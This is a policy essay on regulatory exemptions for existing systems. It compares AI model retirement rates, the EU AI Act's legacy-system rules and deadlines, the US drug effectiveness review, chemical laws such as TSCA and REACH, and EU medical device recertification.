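Exempting coal plants did so much harm because the plants lasted so long. AI models seem to go out of use much faster. Providers of hosted models publish retirement dates, after which requests to the model fail. According to *Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Retire June 15*, a post on a site for programmers, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would retire those two models in June, about 13 months after their release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model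 deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

These examples suggest a mean life of about a year and a half. That may be a little low, because an average of retired models leaves out those that are still running. If the chance of retirement is the same every year, the share of exempt systems still in use after t years is exp(−t/L), where L is their mean life:

| Mean life | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
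| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 years, as for some hosted models | 51% | 26% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3 years | 72% | 51% | 19% | 4% |
| 40 years, as for coal boilers | 98% | 95% | 88% | 78% |

Forty years is a reasonable figure for coal. It implies that 36% of the boilers running in 1977 would still have been running in 2018, slightly less than the actual share.

In the earlier example, a retrofit cost 50 and avoided harm of 20 a year. Over the system's remaining life, it would avoid harm of 30 for the typical hosted model and 800 for the typical coal boiler, so the regulator should exempt the model and retrofit the boiler. But if the exemption led providers to keep old models for three years instead of one and a half, the avoidable harm would be 60, more than the retrofit's cost, and exempting the models would be a mistake.

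AI providers have less reason to keep old models running than coal companies have to keep old plants running. Anthropic says it retires models because keeping them publicly available is expensive and complex. An exemption would give providers a reason to keep paying for that, particularly if the new test were expensive. Some customers would welcome the delay in retirement. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement has drawbacks for people who value a particular model, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for a time after its users protested.

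A published retirement date may also apply to only some of the services that offer a model. endoflife.date, a site that tracks when companies stop supporting software, lists the dates for Anthropic's own API but not for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which also offer Claude. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, so it could put one back into service. No provider could enforce a retirement date for an open-weight model, so a business that has built a product around one can keep it running indefinitely.

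A bigger problem with the comparison is that a service can keep its name and customers while the model behind it changes. Make, which provides a tool for automating office tasks, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any process relying on Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after the retirement date, and told them to switch to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A business that did so kept the same supplier and automated process but used a different model.

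If the law exempts only a particular model, such as Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.6 must pass the test. But Sonnet 4.6 and every later model may inherit an exemption granted to the service, which would then last as long as the service does. ChatGPT has been running for four years, and OpenAI has replaced its underlying model several times. An exemption for ChatGPT as a whole could last indefinitely, much as Duke's plants kept their exemption while the company replaced the parts inside them. Legislators therefore have to say which changes create a new system, as the EU has tried to do in its AI Act.

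Retiring a model also does little about harm that comes from how an organisation uses AI. An insurer that rejects small claims without a human reading them can keep doing so with each new model. If the law exempts existing procedures, the exemption lasts as long as the procedure does, which could easily be ten or twenty years. Exempting existing models may therefore be harmless even in a law where exempting existing uses would be a serious mistake.

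In May 2026, Anthropic's practice resembled a well-designed exemption. Its *Model deprecations* page described models due for retirement as closed to new customers but available to existing ones until a fixed date. By August, the page described such models only as working but no longer recommended. A provider can change its terms like this at any time, so a legislature that counts on quick retirement should write the end date into law.

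Such a date would affect few providers if the forecast is right. With a mean life of 1.5 years, only about 14% of exempt models would still be in use after three years. If models lasted longer than forecast, the exemption would still end at three years. Congress could have set a similar limit in 1977 by ending each boiler's exemption when it reached 30 years of age. This would have cost owners almost nothing if the boilers had closed when everyone expected.

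## Cut-off dates and the changes that end an exemption: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts many existing systems until someone changes them significantly. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent assessment under EU safety law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. They must also show that they have done so through a conformity assessment.

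These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them until technical standards and guidance were ready. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). (CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.)

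The new dates are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before the first set of duties would have started. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products, 12 months later. The legislators explain that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. The delay also lets more systems qualify for the exemption, because the Act treats a high-risk system as existing if it is on the market before the duties start.

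### Article 111, paragraph by paragraph

Article 111 sets the rules for existing systems. Its first paragraph covers AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those that border and visa officials use. Components from before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, according to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 111 AI Act*. The 2026 regulation did not change this paragraph, so its cut-off date now falls four months before the Annex III duties start. A component that enters service in October 2027 seems to fall under the second paragraph instead, so it would have to comply sooner than an older one.

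The second paragraph contains the main exemption. The Act applies to operators of existing high-risk systems only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the cut-off date. "Operators" includes deployers as well as providers, so a company that uses an exempt system is also exempt from its own duties under the high-risk rules. Shavell's argument gives little support for exempting deployers, because many of their duties, such as human oversight, are ongoing.

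Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them. The 2026 regulation didn't move this date, so authorities using Annex III systems have 32 months after the new start date instead of the original four years.

The third paragraph gives providers of older general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until August 2027 to comply. The fourth, which the 2026 regulation added, gave providers of older AI generators four months to start marking their output as artificial.

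| What was already on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI components of large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
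| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to mark output by 2 December 2026 |

None of these provisions exempts a system from Article 5, which bans certain practices. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. Two more took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

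### The dates for four systems

Suppose a software firm sells a retailer a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is an Annex III use, so the cut-off date is 2 December 2027. If the firm makes its first sale in November 2027, the retailer can keep using the tool indefinitely, and neither company has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems unless the tool's design changes significantly.

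A second retailer buys the same tool in January 2028, after the duties have started. This copy is also exempt. According to recital 39 of the 2026 regulation (recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law), the exemption depends on when the firm sold the first unit of that "type and model", where "model" means a version of a product, as it does with cars. The firm lawfully sold one unit in November, so it can keep selling identical ones without certification. If the January sale had been the first, the tool would have needed a conformity assessment before going on sale.

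If a city buys the tool to recruit its own staff, the city and the firm must both comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline applies to systems "intended" for public authorities. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A firm that advertised the tool only to shops might argue that the deadline doesn't apply, but that argument would be hard to defend if the firm had signed a contract with the city.

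The city's deadline could also benefit people who apply to the retailers. Once the firm has redesigned the tool for cities, it may not want to maintain two versions. Moving the retailers to the new version would probably count as a significant change, which would end their exemption.

The fourth system is an image generator launched in July 2026. It isn't normally high-risk, so the December 2027 date is irrelevant. Its provider had to start marking images by 2 December 2026, while a provider that launched a generator in mid-August had to mark them from launch. Since 2 December, the July generator's provider has also needed reasonable safeguards against the intimate images that Article 5 bans, and launching before that date doesn't exempt it.

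### What counts as a significant change

How long the retailer's exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Article 111 doesn't define the phrase, but Recital 177 of the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats it as equivalent to a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

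This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems, because most of them have never had a conformity assessment under the Act. Under a literal reading, every change to them is unforeseen. But it is also hard to say that a change affects a system's compliance with requirements it has never had to meet. CERRE notes a similar problem with general-purpose chatbots, which also have no assessment to compare changes with.

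The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* advises companies to document a system's design before the cut-off date and to control changes carefully afterwards. A regulator could then compare later versions with that document. But the company would have a reason to describe the design as broadly as possible, so that later changes seem to fall within it.

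According to CERRE, official guidance on these questions was still being prepared in June 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk. CERRE has analysed several changes to a hiring tool much like the one above, but that tool had already passed a conformity assessment, so the answers are only a rough guide for an exempt tool.

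**Retraining.** Suppose the retailer retrains the tool every year on the past year's applications. The data are of the same kind, but the tool may become more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. CERRE leaves open whether this would end the exemption. When a system is assessed, its provider can specify in advance how it will keep learning, and changes within those limits don't count as substantial. The provider of an exempt system can't do this because the system isn't assessed.

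The EU's general guidance on product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. This resembles the exception for routine maintenance at American power plants and could lead to similar disputes.

The retailer could also alter the results without retraining, for instance by lowering the score applicants need to reach the shortlist. If it does this through the settings the vendor provides, that is hard to call a change in design, even though it might affect more applicants than retraining would.

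**A new underlying model.** Suppose the vendor replaces the tool's language model with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes considerably. According to CERRE, the legal effect depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated the replacement in its original assessment. For an exempt tool, replacing the part that judges the applicants seems to be a significant change in design on any ordinary reading. The vendor could reply that the retailer still enters the same information and gets the same kind of ranking.

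In CERRE's main example, the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion. It adds performance reviews, attendance records and a feature that analyses videos. CERRE thinks this would probably be a substantial modification. Because the retailer made the change, it would become the provider of the modified system and need a new conformity assessment.

It is less clear whether the retailer keeps the exemption if it uses the unchanged tool on its own employees. Under Recital 177, a significant change in intended purpose ends the exemption, but Article 111 and the 2026 recital mention only changes in design. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but not to override its text, so the retailer could argue that it is still exempt. If that argument succeeded, a company could move an exempt tool from a fairly harmless use to a more harmful one and keep the exemption.

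A company that builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of an older chatbot in 2028 doesn't get the same protection. It becomes the provider of a new high-risk system, because the chatbot was not high-risk before. CERRE finds it harder to classify cases where a personnel department's staff rank applicants themselves but ask a chatbot to summarise and compare the CVs.

**A change in a connected system.** CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second may then perform worse because its developers tested it with the old estimates. Patients may therefore face a new danger even if neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

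CERRE recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU officials have done for older medical devices. Clear lists would also give vendors less reason to leave faults uncorrected. Suppose the vendor discovers that its tool unfairly marks down people who have taken career breaks. Retraining might correct this, but the vendor has a reason not to retrain the tool if it fears losing the exemption. Detroit Edison faced a similar choice over its new turbine blades. The lists could state that a correction of this kind doesn't end an exemption if the provider documents it and tests the result.

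### Later copies of the same product

The rule on later copies makes the European exemption broader than the American one for coal plants. An American power company could keep an old boiler running, but a new boiler built to the same design in 1985 was not exempt. New copies of the hiring firm's software are exempt as long as the design stays the same.

The rule makes some sense for a factory that produces identical devices, because two devices from the same production line would otherwise need different treatment. It is harder to justify for software. A retailer that buys the tool in 2029 didn't arrange its hiring around it before the duties started, so it has no reliance interest for the exemption to protect.

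Later sales can also reverse the result of Shavell's test. Suppose redesigning the tool costs €600,000 however many customers use it, and each copy of the old version does €2,000 of avoidable harm a year for five years. If the firm has sold 30 copies by the cut-off date, the redesign would avoid €300,000 of harm, so exemption is the better choice. But if the firm will sell another 100 copies, those alone will do €1 million of avoidable harm, so it should redesign the tool.

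It is also unclear what a "unit" is when the software runs on the vendor's computers. Every customer may be using the same running program, so the vendor can easily argue that a new customer is using an existing system. On that view, a hosted tool stays exempt until the vendor changes it significantly, however many new customers sign up.

### General-purpose models from before August 2025

The Act doesn't give general-purpose models a permanent exemption. Since 2 August 2025 it has required their providers to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains how it will apply these duties. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's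 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A provider that trained a model in 2023 can't go back and collect the data differently. The guidelines say that it need not retrain the model, or make it "unlearn" material, in any of three situations:

- it is impossible to do this for past actions;
- some of the information about the training data is unavailable;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

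The provider must disclose and justify any such gap in its copyright policy and data summary.

This is close to the approach Shavell's argument supports, since it exempts providers from the retraining but not from the continuing duties. However, a provider that kept poor records may qualify for relief more easily than one that kept good records.

The European Commission also takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. It counts everything the same provider does to a model after the large training run that gives it its general abilities as part of the same model. If a provider released a model in June 2025 and trained it further in March 2027, the updated version would still have until August 2027 to comply. The broad definition does limited harm here because the deadline is fixed. If a court applied it to high-risk systems, a provider could keep updating an exempt system forever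 without losing the exemption. The Commission's guidelines cover only general-purpose models, so a court wouldn't be required to apply the definition to high-risk systems.

If the provider of the image generator launched in July 2026 trained the underlying model itself, using more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, the Commission would probably treat that model as a general-purpose model. The provider would then have had to meet the duties for general-purpose models from the start, because the model came out after August 2025.

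Some older models will go out of use before their deadline. Anthropic has already retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example. If models last a year and a half on average, about a quarter of those in use in August 2025 will still be in use in August 2027.

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until August 2026. A provider that released a model in September 2025 had to comply immediately but could not be fined for almost a year. The Commission can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

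### The December 2026 deadline for marking AI content

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. They can do this with a watermark hidden in the content or with data attached to the file. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission had proposed giving existing generators until 2 February 2027, partly so that a code of practice would be ready in time. The final regulation brought this deadline forward to 2 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that new generators have had to comply since 2 August 2026, when wider labelling duties for providers and deployers also began.

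By late August, Anthropic had explained how it would mark text written by Claude (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Experts quoted in the newsletter's coverage rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. The extra time for existing generators ran out on 2 December, and it is too early to tell how many providers met the deadline. Those that missed it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as Jarovsky notes.

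Providers of hosted generators can meet the deadline more easily than providers of open-weight ones. The Act's exception for free and open-source AI doesn't cover the marking duty, so providers of open-weight generators must also comply, but copies that people downloaded earlier can still produce unmarked images.

### Does the exemption reward a rush to market?

Before the delay became law, critics objected to combining it with the exemption. In April 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted several of them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole". He warned that companies would have an incentive to release systems before the duties start, especially the riskiest systems, which have the most requirements to avoid.

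Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring tool released before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, expected some companies to hurry risky systems onto the market to avoid the cost of complying.

The original Act also exempted systems from before its start date, so this incentive existed before the delay, but the delay extends the exemption to 16 more months of products. If companies release 60 hiring tools a year, about 80 more tools become eligible. The rule on later copies strengthens the incentive to rush, because one lawful sale before the cut-off date protects every identical copy the company sells afterwards. Nobody can yet measure how many companies will do this, since they have another year to make that sale.

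The exemption is meant to give companies legal certainty and time to adapt, and to let people keep using systems they already have (recital 177). The legislators also had good reasons for the delay, since companies would have struggled to prepare for standards that did not yet exist. ITPro reported that businesses welcomed the later dates when negotiators agreed on them in May 2026. Exempt systems are still subject to EU law on data protection, consumer protection and product safety.

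But these are mainly reasons to give companies more time. The 2026 regulation calls the exemption for high-risk systems a "grace period", which normally means extra time to comply, yet private companies never have to comply if they don't change the design. An exemption that ended in 2030 would protect a retailer that needs two years to replace its hiring tool just as well. The Act already sets that deadline for cities, which can depend on a hiring tool as much as a retailer does.

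The effect of an end date for private companies depends largely on whether replacing a tool's underlying model counts as a significant change. If hosted models last a year and a half on average, only about one in six of the tools that rely on them in December 2027 would still use the same model in August 2030. If switching models ends the exemption, most of these tools will have to comply by then anyway, and a 2030 deadline would mainly affect vendors that run their own models or open-weight ones. If it doesn't, nearly all of the tools could still be exempt in 2030, and only a fixed end date would bring them under the Act.

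## Reviewing existing products one by one: drugs, chemicals and medical devices

An exemption treats every product from before the cut-off date alike, whether it works well or does serious harm. Legislators who want to separate the good products from the bad can order a case-by-case review instead. The United States did this with thousands of medicines after passing a law in 1962. About a third of them failed, but a few cases are still open more than sixty years later.

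### The drug effectiveness review

From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. Most companies didn't have to show that the drug worked until October 1962, when Congress added that requirement and extended it to the drugs FDA had already approved. About 4,000 of those were still on the market, according to FDA's *Creating a Mandate for Drug Safety, Lacking a Mandate for Drug Efficacy*.

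The new standard was "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which meant adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else or nothing. FDA could withdraw approval of an old drug if such evidence was lacking, without having to prove that the drug was useless. But the company could keep selling the drug until FDA withdrew approval, and the agency couldn't do so on this ground for the first two years.

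FDA had too few staff to examine thousands of drugs, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment. The academy set up thirty panels of six experts. As Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, they used evidence from the agency, the manufacturers and the scientific literature, as well as their own expertise. They gave each claim made for a drug one of six ratings:

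- effective;
- probably effective;
- possibly effective;
- ineffective;
- "effective, but", for claims they accepted with reservations;
- ineffective as a fixed combination, for products that mixed several drugs without good reason to think each one helped.

The panels finished in 1969, after considering about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. Based on the panels' ratings, FDA then gave makers of "probably effective" drugs 12 months to produce better evidence and makers of "possibly effective" drugs 6 months. If FDA concluded that a drug lacked substantial evidence, its maker had 30 days.

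Rating each claim separately kept many useful drugs on the market. FDA eventually found about two-thirds of the drugs effective for at least one use, over five times the share that passed on every claim. A company could keep selling such a drug if it dropped the unproven claims from the label. An AI review could also rate each use separately. A triage tool might be reliable for adults but not for small children, and a regulator that could only approve or reject the whole tool would have to either allow its use on small children or withhold it from adults.

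### Panalba and the burden of proof

The first big fight was over Panalba, a capsule combining the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin, which the drug company Upjohn had sold since 1957. By Upjohn's count, 23,000 American doctors prescribed Panalba products regularly and patients had received more than 750 million doses. Panalba and similar combinations brought in over $30 million a year, more than 12% of Upjohn's drug sales.

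Thirty experts unanimously rated the combinations ineffective. Novobiocin often caused rashes and liver problems, so patients who took it alongside tetracycline ran an extra risk for no proven benefit. FDA announced in December 1968 that it intended to remove the products from the market, and ordered their removal in May 1969.

Upjohn sued in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan (*Upjohn Company v. Finch*, 1969), and some of its complaints about the procedure were reasonable. It told the court that FDA had named only the chairmen of the two panels that had judged its products. The company had sent FDA a plan for controlled trials in March and was still waiting for an answer. The judge blocked the order until FDA had dealt with Upjohn's objections.

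In September 1969 the FDA published rules that defined a well-controlled study. A company would get a hearing only if it could identify such studies. Upjohn had submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials, and the FDA found only three that reported even partly controlled studies.

In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for FDA. The law allowed the agency to withdraw an approval only on the basis of new information, and Upjohn argued that there was none. The court held that the experts' conclusion was itself new information. It also held that commercial success and wide use by doctors were not, alone, substantial evidence. Upjohn wanted to cross-examine the panel members, but the court agreed with FDA that questioning them could not improve the studies.

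The same reasoning would apply to an AI provider that points to a billion users. If a product has many users, many people may need time to adjust if it is withdrawn, but its popularity doesn't show that it is safe or accurate. Most patients with an infection would have felt better after taking Panalba because the tetracycline in it works on its own, so neither they nor their doctors could have told from this whether the novobiocin had helped.

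The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware also struck down FDA's new rules because the agency hadn't let anyone comment on them first. The same court recounts this in a later decision, *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). FDA issued a new version of the rules in May 1970. By the end of 1971, it had disposed of dozens of requests for hearings without granting one.

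The dispute over hearings reached the Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). The Court agreed that FDA could refuse a hearing when a company's evidence clearly fell short of the standard, reasoning that the agency could never finish the review if it had to hold a hearing for every doubtful drug. A single hearing officer would have needed about 88 years to hold a month-long hearing for each of the roughly 1,050 products FDA had found ineffective by 1984. But the Court also ruled that Hynson had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing. An agency can therefore refuse hearings in weak cases, but only after reviewing the evidence.

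In a companion case decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two ways of avoiding the review. USV Pharmaceutical sold drugs made from an extract of fruit skins for conditions ranging from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. The 1962 law contained a small exemption for old drugs that had never needed an application, and USV argued that it qualified because it had withdrawn its applications before the law passed. The Court disagreed because withdrawing the applications had nothing to do with whether the drugs worked. It also held that the review covered unapproved copies of approved drugs, which could otherwise have stayed on sale after FDA removed the originals as ineffective.

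### Delay and the drugs still under review

Upjohn wanted FDA to slow down, but public health groups thought it was already far too slow. The agency released each panel report only after evaluating it, and by late 1970 it had published fewer than half. Its commissioner expected to finish by July 1971, but 814 reports were still waiting in February 1972. One of them, which cast doubt on many leading cold remedies, took three years to appear.

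The American Public Health Association sued. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that FDA could not give companies an extra 6 or 12 months once it had concluded that evidence was lacking, because Congress had already given them two years. FDA had also left some drugs on sale although the companies had not asked for a hearing within their 30 days. The court ordered FDA to release the remaining reports and said it would set a deadline. That October, it gave FDA four years to finish, with an exception for certain drugs that patients needed while further studies went ahead.

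FDA missed that deadline by a wide margin. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products in its review effective for at least one use and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending. These figures don't include most copies. FDA later estimated that five similar products had been on the market for every approved one. Citeline's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs*, from the mid-1980s, gives an FDA estimate of 1,800 prescription products under review and on sale without an approved application.

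The review still did a lot of good. It removed more than a thousand ineffective drugs and combinations, and it made controlled trials the normal way to test a medicine. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that most of the old studies had been "inadequate beyond belief". Without the review, doctors might have gone on prescribing many of those drugs for decades.

The final cases have moved slowly. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists six that are still open. One, with a case file dating from 1975, concerns Donnatal, which combines a sedative with drugs that relax the gut. FDA did not close another 1970s case, on potassium aminobenzoate, until 2022. FDA's policy allows a drug to stay on the market while its case is open.

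In 2016 FDA told a congressional committee that most of the open cases were waiting on unanswered requests for a hearing and the rest on internal appeals, according to correspondence that Karst (2016) published in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Just under 250 listed products contained the ingredients in question, and about 200 of those products had no FDA approval.

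Neither side has much reason to hurry. The company can sell the drug as long as FDA does nothing, so it gains nothing from pressing for an answer. FDA would have to spend staff time on a hearing about a half-century-old product when those staff could review new drugs. Delay also benefited Upjohn in the Panalba case. About 14 months passed between FDA's first notice and the appeal court's decision. At $30 million a year, Upjohn's combinations would have earned about $35 million in that time.

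Non-prescription medicines were an even larger problem because there were 200,000 to 300,000 of them. Instead of examining each product, FDA chose to review active ingredients by type of medicine, so that one decision on an antacid ingredient could cover every antacid that contained it. Congress's auditors at GAO approved of the approach but not the pace (*FDA's Approach to Reviewing Over-the-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, but Progress Is Slow*). Parts of the review were still unfinished in 2020, when Congress replaced the procedure.

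### Two laws for old chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof for existing chemicals on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but about 62,000 existing chemicals stayed on the market without any review. Before the EPA could order a company to test one, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. To show this, the agency often needed the kind of test results it was trying to obtain. In the law's first three decades, the EPA required tests for only about 200 of the 62,000.

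The EPA found it even harder to restrict a chemical, because it had to prove an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome way of reducing it. Asbestos should have been the easiest case, since doctors had known for decades that it caused cancer. After ten years of work, the agency ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

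The judges thought the EPA had not properly considered milder measures. They also objected to the cost of parts of the ban. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. That objection to the pipe ban was fair, but the court's demand for a comparison of alternatives made any later ban much harder. For the next 25 years the EPA did not use this power to ban another existing chemical. The EPA lost even though everyone agreed that asbestos could kill, whereas the FDA could remove Panalba because Upjohn had no good evidence that the combination worked.

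Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy, and it must decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering the cost of restricting it. It can also order tests more easily. The agency has to keep at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way and finish each within three years, or three and a half with an extension. Companies had to report which chemicals they had made or imported during the previous decade, which reduced the list from about 86,000 chemicals to the roughly 40,000 in commercial use.

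By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued final rules restricting five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated. One of them banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos companies still imported, 35 years after the original ban. The next 20 evaluations were due by mid-2023, even with the extension, and the agency finished none of them in time. In November 2024 a court approved settlements that set new deadlines. Even at the statutory pace of 20 chemicals every three years, evaluating all 40,000 would take 6,000 years. Most probably don't need a full evaluation, but the agency has to know something about a chemical before setting it aside.

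The European Union had tried a similar system. Under a 1993 regulation, governments selected 141 existing chemicals for priority assessment, and officials spent well over a decade on them. The EU's regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH) then moved the work to industry when it took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register data on the chemical's properties and safe use, or stop selling it.

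Existing chemicals had staged deadlines, based mainly on quantity:

| Amount per company | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 tonnes a year or more, and some especially hazardous chemicals in smaller amounts | 2010 |
| 100 tonnes or more | 2013 |
| 1 tonne or more | 2018 |

Companies that sold the same chemical had to share their data, which reduced the cost and avoided repeating tests on animals. Companies had told the EU in advance that they might register about 143,000 chemicals, but giving this notice cost almost nothing. By the last deadline they had registered 21,551 chemicals in nearly 90,000 registrations. Many of the others were probably not sold in large enough quantities to require registration. The deadlines gave regulators both the data and a much better list of the chemicals in use.

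But much of the data was poor. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first checked mainly that a file was complete, and registration does not mean that the agency has approved the chemical. A company could fill a gap by arguing that it didn't need a test or that results for a similar chemical were good enough. When ECHA inspected files in detail, it found gaps in most of them, though that share is probably higher than the true average because the agency picked files that looked doubtful. A 2018 study by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment also found gaps, with about a third of the files it examined on high-volume chemicals lacking required information.

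The original regulation required ECHA to inspect only 5% of files, a share the EU raised to 20% in 2020. A company that expects a 5% chance of inspection can save money by leaving out a test, particularly if the only consequence is being asked to do it later. REACH still produced far more information than the American law did. It would have produced better information if a registration had lapsed whenever the company failed to correct a serious gap.

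### Recertifying medical devices

When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, companies had to pass a review, but there weren't enough reviewers. The EU adopted the stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Many older devices already had certificates but now needed new ones from notified bodies, which are private organisations that manufacturers pay to examine a device's design and clinical evidence.

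The notified bodies also had to qualify under the new rules before they could issue certificates. Only about 20 had done so when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. They had to examine more evidence for each device and replace the old certificates within three years.

The European Commission described the result in January 2023, when it asked for more time. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission counted 22,793 old certificates due to expire between 2022 and May 2024, 17,095 of them between January and May 2024. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by the end of that period. Hospitals could have lost thousands of devices, including some that had worked safely for years, because the paperwork was unfinished.

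The EU had already postponed the regulation's starting date by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it moved the deadline for existing devices from 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024, and they could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. Companies that had applied could therefore keep selling despite the shortage of reviewers, while those that had done nothing still lost the right to sell in 2024.

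The extension was probably unavoidable by 2023, but it penalised manufacturers that had paid early for recertification, since their slower competitors could keep selling without it. Companies had also learned from the earlier postponements that a deadline might move. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform, which would replace the current five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews based on the device's risk. This would cut the permanent workload as well as the backlog. If 22,793 certificates each needed renewal every five years, notified bodies would have to process about 4,600 renewals a year in addition to new applications.

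### Evidence, defaults and priorities

The four reviews differ most in who had to produce evidence and what happened until someone made a decision:

| Review | Who produced the evidence | While a decision was pending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drugs | The company | The drug stayed on sale | 1,051 of 3,443 products found not effective by 1984 |
| US chemicals, 1976 law | Mostly the agency | The chemical stayed on sale | About 200 of 62,000 tested in three decades |
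| EU chemicals | The company, by a fixed date | The chemical stayed on sale if registered | 21,551 registered by 2018, many with gaps |
| EU devices | The company | The device stayed on sale until a deadline, which moved | 1,990 new certificates by October 2022 |

An AI review should put the burden of proof on providers, because they know how they built the system and can test it more cheaply than a regulator can. But a provider of a general model may know little about how an insurer or a hospital uses it, so the deployer should supply the evidence about its use. For the triage tool, the provider could report the tool's error rates, and the hospital could report how often nurses overruled it and what happened to those patients. Reviewers should also repeat some of the tests themselves, since experience with REACH suggests that companies may submit poor evidence when they don't expect anyone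 to check it.

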